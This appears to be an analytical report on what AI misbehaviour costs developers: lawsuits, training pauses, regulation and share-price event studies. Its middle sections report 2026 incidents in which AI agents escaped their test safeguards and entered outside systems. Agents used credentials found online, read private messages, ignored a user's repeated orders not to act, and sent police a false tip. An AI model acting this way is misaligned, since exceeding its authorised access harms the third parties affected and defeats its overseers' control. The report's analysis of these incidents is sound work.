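Character.AI, a start-up whose users chat with invented characters, faced such claims earlier, with more visible consequences. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

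In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech, and she allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product. Garcia never had to prove her claims, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. They did not disclose the terms, so the most advanced cases of this kind have produced neither a verdict nor a public settlement amount. Kentucky's attorney general also sued Character.AI in January 2026.

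By then the company had already made its largest concession, a ban on under-18s having open-ended conversations with its characters, the main thing the app offered. It announced the ban in October 2025 and enforced it from late November. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that earlier safety measures had driven away many teenagers and that he expected more to leave.

Character.AI is private and does not publish accounts, so the effect on its revenue can only be estimated roughly. The company had about 20 million monthly users when it announced the ban, and said that fewer than a tenth of them reported being under 18. It expected to end 2025 with a revenue run rate of about $50 million. If teenagers made up a tenth of users and paid as often as adults, losing all of them would cost about $5 million a year. Their true share was probably higher, because children lie about their age,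 but they are also less likely to have a credit card. Outside estimates of app traffic don't help much, since they can't distinguish a teenager who left because of the ban from an adult who lost interest.

Teenagers were leaving because the app had become safer and less fun, not because it had harmed users. The company accepted the loss, whatever its size, under pressure from parents, courts and politicians. When people use a product for companionship, fixing its harms can drive away users who had tolerated them.

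### People distrust AI and use it anyway

Surveys give a different impression of how the public feels. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% said they used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Yet 62% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week.

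Part of the gap arises because the questions measure different things. Someone can worry about what AI will do to jobs or elections and still want its help with a letter. "Using AI" also covers features people did not choose, such as automatic summaries in a search engine, so frequent use is poor evidence of approval. The people who distrust AI most may also use it least, so the two majorities may overlap less than they seem to.

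But distrust also has little influence on people who do use chatbots. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the same advice, telling some that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People who thought an AI had written it trusted it less and rated it lower, but the flattery changed their opinions just as much. If this holds outside the laboratory, surveys about trust are a weak guide to how people will respond to a chatbot's advice.

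Distrust of AI in general also gives a user no reason to prefer one developer to another. A person who dislikes ChatGPT's flattery can switch, but every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested flattered its users too. To avoid the problem, they would have to give up chatbots, which many people find useful or comforting. Business customers, who have contracts and their own reputations to protect, choose their suppliers for other reasons.

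## What did the 2026 agent incidents cost?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered other organisations' computer systems during tests and training. The best-documented harm to the developers is lost time. OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models, the second time for 11 days, and held back a model it had planned to release in October. The legal costs could be larger but are much less certain. California is suing OpenAI, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several developers, and Australia is planning new laws after an intrusion that broke no existing Australian law. Share prices and revenue growth are poor measures of the damage because too many other things affected them.

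### What the agents did

The developers' safeguards failed to contain the agents, and the developers learned what had happened only afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| April to July | Anthropic | Claude models entered the systems of three organisations |
| May | Google | A Gemini model entered the systems of three companies |
| 18 June | OpenAI | An agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and opened some private files |
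| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models |
| Summer | OpenAI | Agents behaved in unapproved ways on three US government websites |
| 20 September | OpenAI | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot |

The details of the Anthropic and Google cases come from a list in Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, which also says that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue*, by Conger, Swanson and Kang, names Anthropic, Google and Meta among the developers whose agents hacked or tried to breach outside organisations.

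In Meta's best-known case, its Muse agent read an employee's private messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. More than 24 internal posts described Muse acting unprompted. Meta called these isolated incidents and blamed several on hallucinations.

OpenAI kept finding incidents for months. In late July, it disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had also accessed four other services (Abdullahi, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). In September, it published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). In October, it disclosed another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of those four critical but had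 taken months to find or disclose them (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. The two totals measure different things, since one loss of control could affect several organisations or none. Both also depend on how hard OpenAI looked for incidents, so multiplying either by an average cost per incident would not give a meaningful total cost.

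### The training pauses

OpenAI first stopped part of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Condon (2026) dates the halt to July in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The halt became public on 18 August, when Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives further details.

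| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | 28 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October, after 11 days |

The second pause followed the incident of 20 September, though OpenAI announced it several days later. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had restarted training and "internal inference", which means running the models for its own staff. OpenAI's researchers had therefore lost both training time and the use of their best tools. Customers could still use the models already released, so the pause did not directly interrupt sales.

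OpenAI has not given a cost for either pause. One possible cost is idle computing power. For comparison, Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX prices a large supply of computing power at $1.25 billion a month, so leaving that much unused for 11 days would waste about $460 million. The amount of computing power OpenAI had assigned to the paused training is unknown. Its waste could have been far lower if it used the machines for other work, or higher if the training needed more machines than the SpaceX agreement covers.

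OpenAI also lost some finished work in the September pause. The company said it would not resume training the model involved and would start a new run instead, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The amount of work lost depends on how far the old run had got and how much of its data and code the new one could reuse.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. OpenAI would probably have had to do some of this work eventually, so counting the whole pause as lost time exaggerates the loss. But OpenAI still had security work to do after the pause ended. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more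 weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic also halted some evaluations and paused some training environments. These pauses may have delayed its products less than a full stop to training would have, but a developer can't safely release a model without testing it. Checking past activity also takes effort. Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had examined hundreds of millions of records for intrusions into Australian government services. It found none, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*. Software can do most of such a search, so the number of records is a poor measure of the effort involved.

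### The model OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) describes this as a delay over safety concerns. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

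A delay costs the company the extra sales the new model would have made in the meantime. A cancellation costs much more because it also wastes much of what the company spent building the model. Even then, the loss is smaller than the new model's expected revenue, because many customers would have switched to it from an older OpenAI model. The main danger is that some of these customers will choose a competitor's model and stay with it.

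It is also unclear how much of this loss the earlier incidents caused. A model that exceeds its authority would be a faulty product even without the publicity about Hugging Face. Businesses give agents access to email, files and payments, and would have found the fault themselves. But developers often release models with known faults and repair them later. After two months of headlines about escaped agents, OpenAI risked much more by doing that. The publicity probably made the company more cautious, and the decision may have saved it from a more expensive failure after release.

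Extra safety work is another cost. OpenAI says it is "investing significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but it gave no amount. If staff who move to security would otherwise have improved a product, the company loses that improvement as well as paying their salaries.

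### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office claims that OpenAI knew certain models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material.

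OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

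The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two named defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the defendants would owe a combined $400,000. If it instead counted each Californian whom OpenAI had misled about safety, and there were a million of them, the defendants would owe $5 billion. These figures illustrate how wide a range a company's lawyers have to prepare for, and are not forecasts.

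California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct. Those profits could be hard to calculate because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. The state would have to show how much OpenAI earned or saved by testing the models carelessly.

Court-ordered changes to OpenAI's testing might cost more than the penalties. The state's second claim is that the testing is a public nuisance, something that harms or endangers a community. A court that agreed could order OpenAI to remove the danger. If the order added a week of checks to every large training run, it would delay OpenAI by a week each time but wouldn't delay competitors outside the case. The order would cost OpenAI little if it only required safeguards the company had already adopted.

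The Associated Press counts at least eight states besides California that have sued OpenAI, but describes their suits as concerning ChatGPT's harm to children and vulnerable adults. Those suits belong with the private lawsuits over chatbot conversations, not with the costs of the agent incidents. The legal response to the incidents is therefore narrower than some accounts suggest. The Daily Caller News Foundation, for example, describes California as one of a dozen states suing OpenAI over a lack of safety measures.

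### The federal investigations

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, which carries a New York Times report, cites one unnamed person who said the agency will examine whether the companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. The person also said the agency plans to demand information and seek testimony from top executives.

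The same person said that the FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. If so, the attack can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have widened or sped it up, and part of the eventual cost would have arisen even without the attack.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. He compared AI systems to tools and objected to talking about them as if they were people. A developer that blames a "rogue" agent is therefore unlikely to persuade him. However, the FTC under Ferguson has mostly regulated business less aggressively, and President Trump says he wants to encourage AI. The day before the FTC's confirmation, AI executives signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House, and the meeting produced no move towards new regulation.

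OpenAI also faces a Senate inquiry. Congress can demand documents and question executives in public, but it can't fine a company. The direct cost is mostly lawyers' and managers' time. The inquiry could matter more if it turned up evidence that California or private plaintiffs could use.

### Australia's response to a minor intrusion

The Medicare intrusion led to a government taskforce, a rapid review, a parliamentary hearing and plans for a new law, even though Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it minor. The agent had been looking for information on public spending on medicines, and Australian authorities said it did not reach any individual's personal data.

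Much of the trouble came from how OpenAI handled the incident. The agent entered the portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a general inbox. Defence Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before that email, when the company had already known for weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses officials' emails and text messages to trace the delays and the worry in Canberra.

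OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said staff had treated the intrusion as a technical problem and tried to contact their technical counterparts, which was not enough. Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* that OpenAI avoided some of the publicity because Altman did not attend. Kwon also said that OpenAI had reported a later breach, involving the government of New South Wales, within 48 hours. The company is setting up a local team to study how to manage the risks, another expense it has not put a figure on.

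OpenAI will probably escape punishment. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current Australian law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Other developers will bear part of the burden instead. The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including compulsory incident reporting, a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by AI. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*. The rules would apply to Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI, which makes this a clear case of shared industry reputation.

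The incidents may not be the only reason for the rules, and companies would get some benefit in return for the cost of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting. At present, a developer that reports an intrusion attracts criticism that a silent competitor may escape, and a common rule would reduce that disadvantage. Australia also expects to give companies some protection from penalties when they report promptly. This would lower the cost of reporting a failure, though the failure itself might be just as expensive.

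### Victims and customers

Many of the organisations that the agents entered were probably third parties with no subscription to cancel. They could sue, complain to a regulator or pay for better defences. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the announcement of the lawsuit by Bonta's office, argues that the public should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's experiments. As with Wolf River's lost sales, the developer bears the cost of those defences only if someone recovers the money from it.

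US government agencies can be both victims of these incidents and customers of AI companies. OpenAI's agents used login details they had found online to collect data from the Census Bureau, and reposted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on an online forum. According to the research firm Transluce, agents also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. The agencies' public responses were mild. The SEC said that no non-public information had been accessed, and the Education Department said it had found no effect on its website or databases. Neither response included suspending OpenAI's products.

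That may reflect how little harm the agents did in these cases. It could also reflect how hard it is to change suppliers when several have had similar incidents. A cautious agency might limit what an agent can do instead of cancelling the developer's contract. Such a restriction would reduce the developer's future sales without an announcement.

After the reports about Muse and other agents, Signal blocked screenshots of its app to make it harder for agents to read private messages. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, said the remedy was incomplete because agents could get at messages in other ways. If many apps did the same, agents would become less useful, including those from developers whose products had behaved well.

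Business users have complained too. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, said two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to access apps on its employees' accounts. One user had told the bot four times not to act on its own. NewCore has a commercial interest in publicising such behaviour, and the agents got no employee data through those attempts. But the complaint concerns the product's own users, who can stop paying for it, so it is more likely than an intrusion into a stranger's server to cost the developer sales.

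### Why share prices reveal so little

OpenAI has no listed shares, so investors' reactions could appear only in the share prices of related companies. Alphabet and Meta compete with OpenAI and also had incidents themselves, while Microsoft and the Japanese investment company SoftBank own stakes in OpenAI. There was a lot of other news on the days when incidents became public, which complicates the obvious test of comparing these companies' returns with the market's.

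| Date in 2026 | News about the incidents | Other influences on share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face attack | The usual season for technology companies' quarterly results |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses the US government incidents, then its second pause | Trump and China's president agree that week to share information on AI dangers |
| 30 September | The FTC confirms its investigation | The White House pledge the day before; a higher estimate of US economic growth |
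| 16 October | Press coverage of four more OpenAI incidents | New worries on Wall Street about the US economy |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | A subpoena in October had given investors some warning |

A share price reflects all the news at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one event. Over four trading days, from Friday 25 to Wednesday 30 September, investors learned about the government websites, the training pause, the postponed model, the White House pledge and the FTC investigation. The first three were bad news for OpenAI, but the pledge may have reassured investors that stricter rules were not coming.

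It is uncertain whether an OpenAI failure would help or hurt Alphabet and Meta. It could send them customers, but it could also make regulation of the whole industry more likely. If the two effects cancelled out, their share prices would not move even though both effects were real.

The companies are so large that small losses can't be detected in their market value. Alphabet was worth $3.66 trillion in March 2026. If its value varied as much from day to day as in the Gemini calculation, an abnormal fall would have to be at least about $108 billion to be statistically significant. An incident could therefore cost Alphabet $20 billion, and an analyst couldn't distinguish the fall from ordinary daily variation.

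An incident at OpenAI would also be hard to detect in Microsoft's share price, because Microsoft earns most of its money elsewhere. Suppose its stake in OpenAI made up 7% of its market value, and an incident made OpenAI worth 10% less. Microsoft's shares should then fall by 0.7%, less than half of a typical day's unexplained movement. An analyst would need about 18 such disclosures on separate days, each with the same effect, before the average fall became statistically significant. The later ones would probably move the shares less, because they would no longer surprise investors.

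SoftBank is a better candidate in principle because OpenAI makes up more of its value. If the stake were 40% of SoftBank's value, the same news would lower its shares by 4%. But if the shares' unexplained variation were 3% a day, the test statistic would be only −1.3. SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm, so chip news can mask the effect of OpenAI news on its share price. Tokyo's market closes long before California's working day begins, so the right event date is usually the day after an American announcement.

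### OpenAI kept growing

OpenAI's run rate and valuation reportedly rose during the period of the incidents. Some of the reports rely on unnamed sources, and a valuation reported during fundraising talks is not a price that investors have paid. Still, the reports make it very unlikely that customers left in large numbers.

The incidents may still have caused a smaller loss. Businesses often buy software on annual contracts, so a customer that lost confidence in July might not leave until the following spring. New customers may also have signed up for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a better model. Some investors may even have valued OpenAI more highly after the incidents, because agents that can break into a well-defended company are plainly capable. The valuation would show only the net effect of that gain and any losses from the same incidents, such as those from the resulting lawsuits.

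Delays are especially hard to see in a growing company's figures. Suppose a developer's run rate rises by $2 billion a month, and a pause delays all of that growth by 11 days. From then on, the run rate is about $700 million lower than it would have been without the pause, so the company loses about $700 million in revenue each year. But the run rate still climbs by more than $23 billion over the first 12 months, so anyone comparing figures published months apart would see only rapid growth.

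OpenAI's actual loss from the pauses is probably smaller in proportion, because existing products stayed on sale and other work continued. It could be larger if delaying the model gave a competitor time to win customers who then stayed.

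## What do studies of many companies show?

A single fall in share price is hard to interpret, but averaging over many events removes much of the noise. Research on polluters and on British financial firms suggests that companies lose several times the legal penalty when they wrong their customers or investors, but little more than the penalty when they harm outsiders. Studies of AI failures also find losses, but they mostly cover businesses that use AI, and they group misalignment with errors and privacy lapses. None of these studies gives a reliable average cost for a developer whose model misbehaves.

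### Why it matters who the victims are

A good reputation is worth money because people who trust a company trade with it on better terms. If a bank's customers find out that it sold them unsuitable policies, some will leave and others will want a discount to stay. Investors who learn that managers held back bad news will pay less for the shares. Third parties can't punish a company this way because they don't trade with it. A family beside a polluted river may never have bought anything from the factory upstream, and the factory's customers still get the same goods at the same price. Unless a court or regulator steps in, the company keeps what it saved by polluting.

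Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) tested this idea on companies that broke environmental rules in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. Their sample had 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, according to a summary of the same name by the asset manager Mirova. Companies lost a statistically significant amount of market value, and the loss was larger where the legal penalties were larger. But the loss was about as large as those penalties, so little of it could count as a reputational penalty.

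Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original calculation and confirmed its result, then applied the same method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the reputational penalty was again too small to distinguish from zero.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) compared both kinds of victim in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They studied 40 penalties that Britain's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange imposed on listed companies or their subsidiaries between 2001 and 2011. At the time, the regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation, then published the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. Investors therefore learned the whole legal cost at once and had little reason to expect private lawsuits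 later, since these are rare in Britain.

In 26 cases the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage policies. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, for example by neglecting checks against money laundering. The table gives averages over the three days around the announcement, as a percentage of the company's market value.

| | Customers or investors | Third parties |
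|---|---|---|
| Cumulative abnormal return | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Change in value beyond fine and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Companies that had wronged customers or investors lost 2.62% of their value but had to pay out only 0.31%. The remaining 2.31% is the reputational penalty. Companies that had harmed third parties paid larger fines on average, but their shares rose slightly. That rise could easily be chance or, as Armour and colleagues suggest, investors' relief that the regulator had found nothing worse.

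Across all 40 cases, the reputational penalty was 1.41% of market value. The paper highlights that this is about nine times the average fine, but it is only about five times the fine and compensation combined. The difference matters when applying the ratio to an AI company, because a developer's largest legal cost may be damages or a settlement rather than a fine.

Some of the fall might reflect profits a company would lose by having to stop the misconduct. To check, Armour and colleagues compared misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as selling unsuitable products, with misconduct that had not, such as poor protection of customers' data. The reputational losses were no larger in the first group, so lost profits probably don't explain them.

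The customer result depends on unusually clean cases. The researchers began with 83 penalties against listed companies and dropped more than half, mostly because news had leaked early. When they put nearly all of them back, the average fall in the customer cases halved to 1.32%. That fall was no longer significant on the ordinary test, but it was still significant on a test that ranks the returns, which gives less weight to extreme ones. AI failures look much more like the dropped cases, because news of them also tends to come out in stages.

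The third-party result has a different weakness, its small sample of 14 cases. The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about two percentage points on either side of the average, so the true average could be a fall of nearly 2%. The environmental studies make a large undetected penalty less likely, because they reached the same conclusion with many more companies.

### Which AI failures fall on each side?

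Many of the failures already described had victims who were not the developer's customers.

| Failure | Who suffered | Customers or third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's threats | Users | Customers, though they paid nothing |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Users, and in the worst cases their families | Mostly customers |
| Grok Bot's attempts to get into NewCore's apps | A business using the product | Customer |
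| Google's false statements about Wolf River | A company that people searched for | Third party |
| Grok's sexualised images | The people in the photographs | Mostly third parties |
| Intrusions by agents under test | The organisations whose systems the agents entered | Mostly third parties |

If AI companies resemble the firms in these studies, the market will probably punish the first three kinds of failure, and punishment for the last three will come mainly from the law. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and his co-authors argue that regulators should therefore impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties.

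The theory also assumes that customers know they have been harmed and care about it. People who buy an unsuitable mortgage policy eventually discover that it cost them money, but users of a flattering chatbot may never discover any harm. A developer can therefore wrong its own customers without losing many of them, as with GPT-4o.

In other cases the theory may predict too small a penalty. When an agent breaks into a stranger's server, the victim is a third party, but business customers get evidence about the quality of the product, including what the same agent might do with their own files. By contrast, a bank that neglects checks on money laundering gives its ordinary depositors no reason to think it will cheat them. Customers also have their own reputations to protect. The American government agency that apparently left Grok out of its plans after the antisemitic posts was not their target,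 but it still had a reason to avoid being associated with Grok.

A failure that harms only outsiders should therefore cost a developer more if its customers use the same model for similar work. The Hugging Face attack came from agents that could act on computers, and many businesses want to buy such agents. Grok's sexualised pictures harmed the people in them, but didn't make it riskier for most of Grok's customers to keep using it to write or search.

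### What happens to share prices after AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' market value on average. Shares fell more at small companies than at large ones, and more after recent failures than after older ones. Accuracy failures caused the largest losses, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

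This order partly fits the distinction between customers and third parties. An inaccurate answer usually harms the person who asked for it, while a biased system often harms someone else, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects. Privacy failures fit less well, since they ranked only third even though the leaked data often belongs to customers.

The main lesson for alignment is that the costliest type of failure may consist mostly of ordinary errors. Alphabet's shares fell more after the Bard advertisement than after Gemini's images, which fits this pattern. But the types overlap, and Gemini's images could count as a failure of either accuracy or fairness.

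A ranking also means little unless the differences between the types are large. Suppose the 120 failures divided evenly into four groups of 30, and each company's unexplained variation was 1.5% a day. Over a three-day window, the averages of two groups would have to differ by about 1.3 percentage points to be statistically significant. That is half the fall that Armour and colleagues found when companies had wronged their customers or investors. The order of neighbouring types, such as safety and privacy, could therefore easily change in another sample.

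The result for small companies is easier to believe because other research supports it. In the British study, the reputational penalty was about 0.9 percentage points smaller for a company ten times as large, though the evidence for this was fairly weak. One faulty product is a bigger share of a small company's business, and investors already know more about large companies. The average from a study like this one therefore probably overstates the percentage loss for Alphabet or Microsoft. In 2026, Alphabet was worth more than ten times as much as the largest company in the British sample, so the trend can't safely be extended that far.

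The growing damage from recent failures has at least two possible explanations. Investors may have become more alert to AI, or companies may have begun using AI for more important work, so that each failure harms more people. Only the first explanation would mean that the same failure now costs a company more.

### An average fall of 21%

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report by far the largest published figure in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*. They examined five American banks and financial firms that had AI incidents and found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04%. The same percentage loss applied to Alphabet's market value before the Gemini images incident would be about $377 billion, five times the abnormal loss on the day Alphabet's shares fell.

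Five companies are too few for a general estimate, because one or two can determine the average. If two companies lost 50% and the other three lost less than 2%, the average loss would be about 21%, which is far from what any of them lost. If the individual losses had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would also be very wide, from a loss of about 46% to a gain of about 4%.

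It is also doubtful that the AI incidents caused falls of this size. Financial companies rarely lose a fifth of their value quickly unless investors doubt they can pay their debts or keep making money. Durongkadej and colleagues found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than companies without them. They attribute this to the incidents, but a company already in trouble might cut corners with its software, or attract journalists who find its AI failures. In that case the weak finances would explain both the incident and the falling share price.

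The same study reports that the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. This would be a case of shared industry reputation. A 0.13% loss is a lot of money for a whole industry, but it is far smaller than a sector's ordinary movements. If the industry's unexplained variation were 0.5% a day, the test statistic for an average over five separate incidents would be only about −0.3. Including hundreds of financial companies would not make the estimate much more precise, because their shares tend to move together.

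### How investors priced AI risk after ChatGPT's release

A company's value can also fall before anything goes wrong, if investors expect failures. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, look for this effect in the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They argue that the release made investors more aware of both what AI could do and the harm it could cause, such as data breaches, discrimination and false information.

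They start with a model of tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. Each company has a level of AI use, z, and a quality of risk management, s, both between 0 and 1. The probability of a serious failure is:

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here p₀ is the probability for a company that uses no AI, and η is how much AI adds to that probability for a company with the worst possible management. Because of the square, improvements help the worst-managed companies most. Suppose p₀ is 1%, η is 8% and the company uses as much AI as it can (z = 1). Raising s from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the probability from about 6.1% to 4.9%, while raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts it only from 1.3% to 1.1%.

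Poor management also makes each failure more expensive in the model, so careless companies lose more often and lose more each time. Their value suffers in two ways:

value = (normal cash flow − expected loss from failures) ÷ (usual required return + tail-risk premium)

The tail-risk premium is the extra return investors want for holding shares that might suddenly crash. It lowers a company's value even if the expected loss is tiny. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year forever and investors require a return of 10%, which makes it worth $1 billion. If they start to require 10.4%, its value falls by about 4%, to $962 million, even though its expected earnings haven't changed.

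Ceccarelli and Wang measure risk management with environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from the rating firm MSCI, dated before ChatGPT's release. From one trading day before the release to ten days after it, the fifth of companies with the lowest scores had an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −2.9%, while the fifth with the highest scores averaged about 1.0%. The paper reports this gap as 4 percentage points.

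Nearly all of the effect was among the lowest-rated companies, as the model predicts. After the researchers allowed for industry, size, debt and other characteristics, the lowest fifth did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, while the differences among better-rated companies were too small to be significant. The lowest-rated companies did another 4.8 points worse if they were also heavily exposed to AI. Only the social part of the score was clearly linked to returns, and within it the ratings for data privacy and security had one of the strongest links. Companies with better scores also went on to have fewer cyberattacks and data breaches in 2023 and 2024, so the scores seem to measure something real about how companies manage risk.

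All these returns come from the same few weeks. If investors turned against poorly rated companies in early December 2022 for another reason, it would have affected hundreds of shares at once and made the result look far more certain than it was. Ceccarelli and Wang corrected for shares moving together and still found the effect. They also tested a second event, Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, which many people linked to concerns about safety. Poorly rated companies again did worse, but the lowest fifth trailed the middle by only 0.8 points, which just misses the usual standard of significance.

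### Option prices and later returns

Ceccarelli and Wang used put options to test whether investors feared crashes or just expected lower profits. A put option lets its owner sell a share at a fixed price, so one that fixes a price far below today's share price works like insurance against a crash. If this insurance becomes more expensive relative to options that protect against smaller falls, investors are probably more worried about a very large loss.

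After ChatGPT's release, crash insurance became more expensive for companies with low ESG scores relative to those with high scores. This result is significant only at the 10% level, but a second measure, which compares how investors priced large losses and large gains, is significant at the usual 5% level. Analysts did not change their profit forecasts any more for poorly rated companies than for others. The researchers conclude that investors were mainly demanding a larger premium for bearing the risk of rare, large losses.

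Neither option-price measure moved significantly more at companies with high AI exposure, where the change should have been biggest if fear of AI failures was the cause. Ceccarelli and Wang say that their options sample was smaller and noisier, and that the price of crash protection might have risen for all badly managed companies. Both points are reasonable, but the second makes it harder to tell fear of AI from a general fear of bad management.

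If investors want a premium for holding risky shares, those shares should earn more in periods when no disaster happens. The researchers tested this with a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in the lowest-rated fifth of companies with high AI exposure and bet against the highest-rated fifth. It gained about 55% from January 2023 to December 2024. The same strategy gained about 16% among companies with low AI exposure, and no significant gain remained there after adjustment for common sources of risk.

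The 55% looks far too large to be mainly a tail-risk premium. After adjustment it amounts to about 0.08% a day, or roughly 20% a year. If investors had started to require an extra 20 percentage points a year from the lowest-rated companies, the example company worth $1 billion would have lost two thirds of its value under a permanent premium, and more than a quarter under one lasting only two years. The gap after ChatGPT's release was 4%, so luck, unexpectedly good profits or a correction of the first fall must explain most of the later gain. Each side of the portfolio held only about 42 companies, and Ceccarelli and Wang say the exact size of the gain is not the important result.

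The study is evidence that investors may mark down a careless deployer, but it doesn't measure the cost of misalignment to a developer. The researchers left out technology companies to study businesses that adopt AI rather than build it. An ESG score covers matters such as data security, product safety and the treatment of staff, and a company can do well on all of them while using another company's badly aligned model. Investors' reactions would affect developers only indirectly, if deployers worried enough about their own share prices to choose safer models.

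### A warning from cyberattacks

Researchers have studied share prices after cyberattacks for over twenty years, using data on many more events than anyone has for AI. They have usually concluded that attacks cause a small but statistically significant loss. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) found a loss of the usual size but showed that it might be due to chance.

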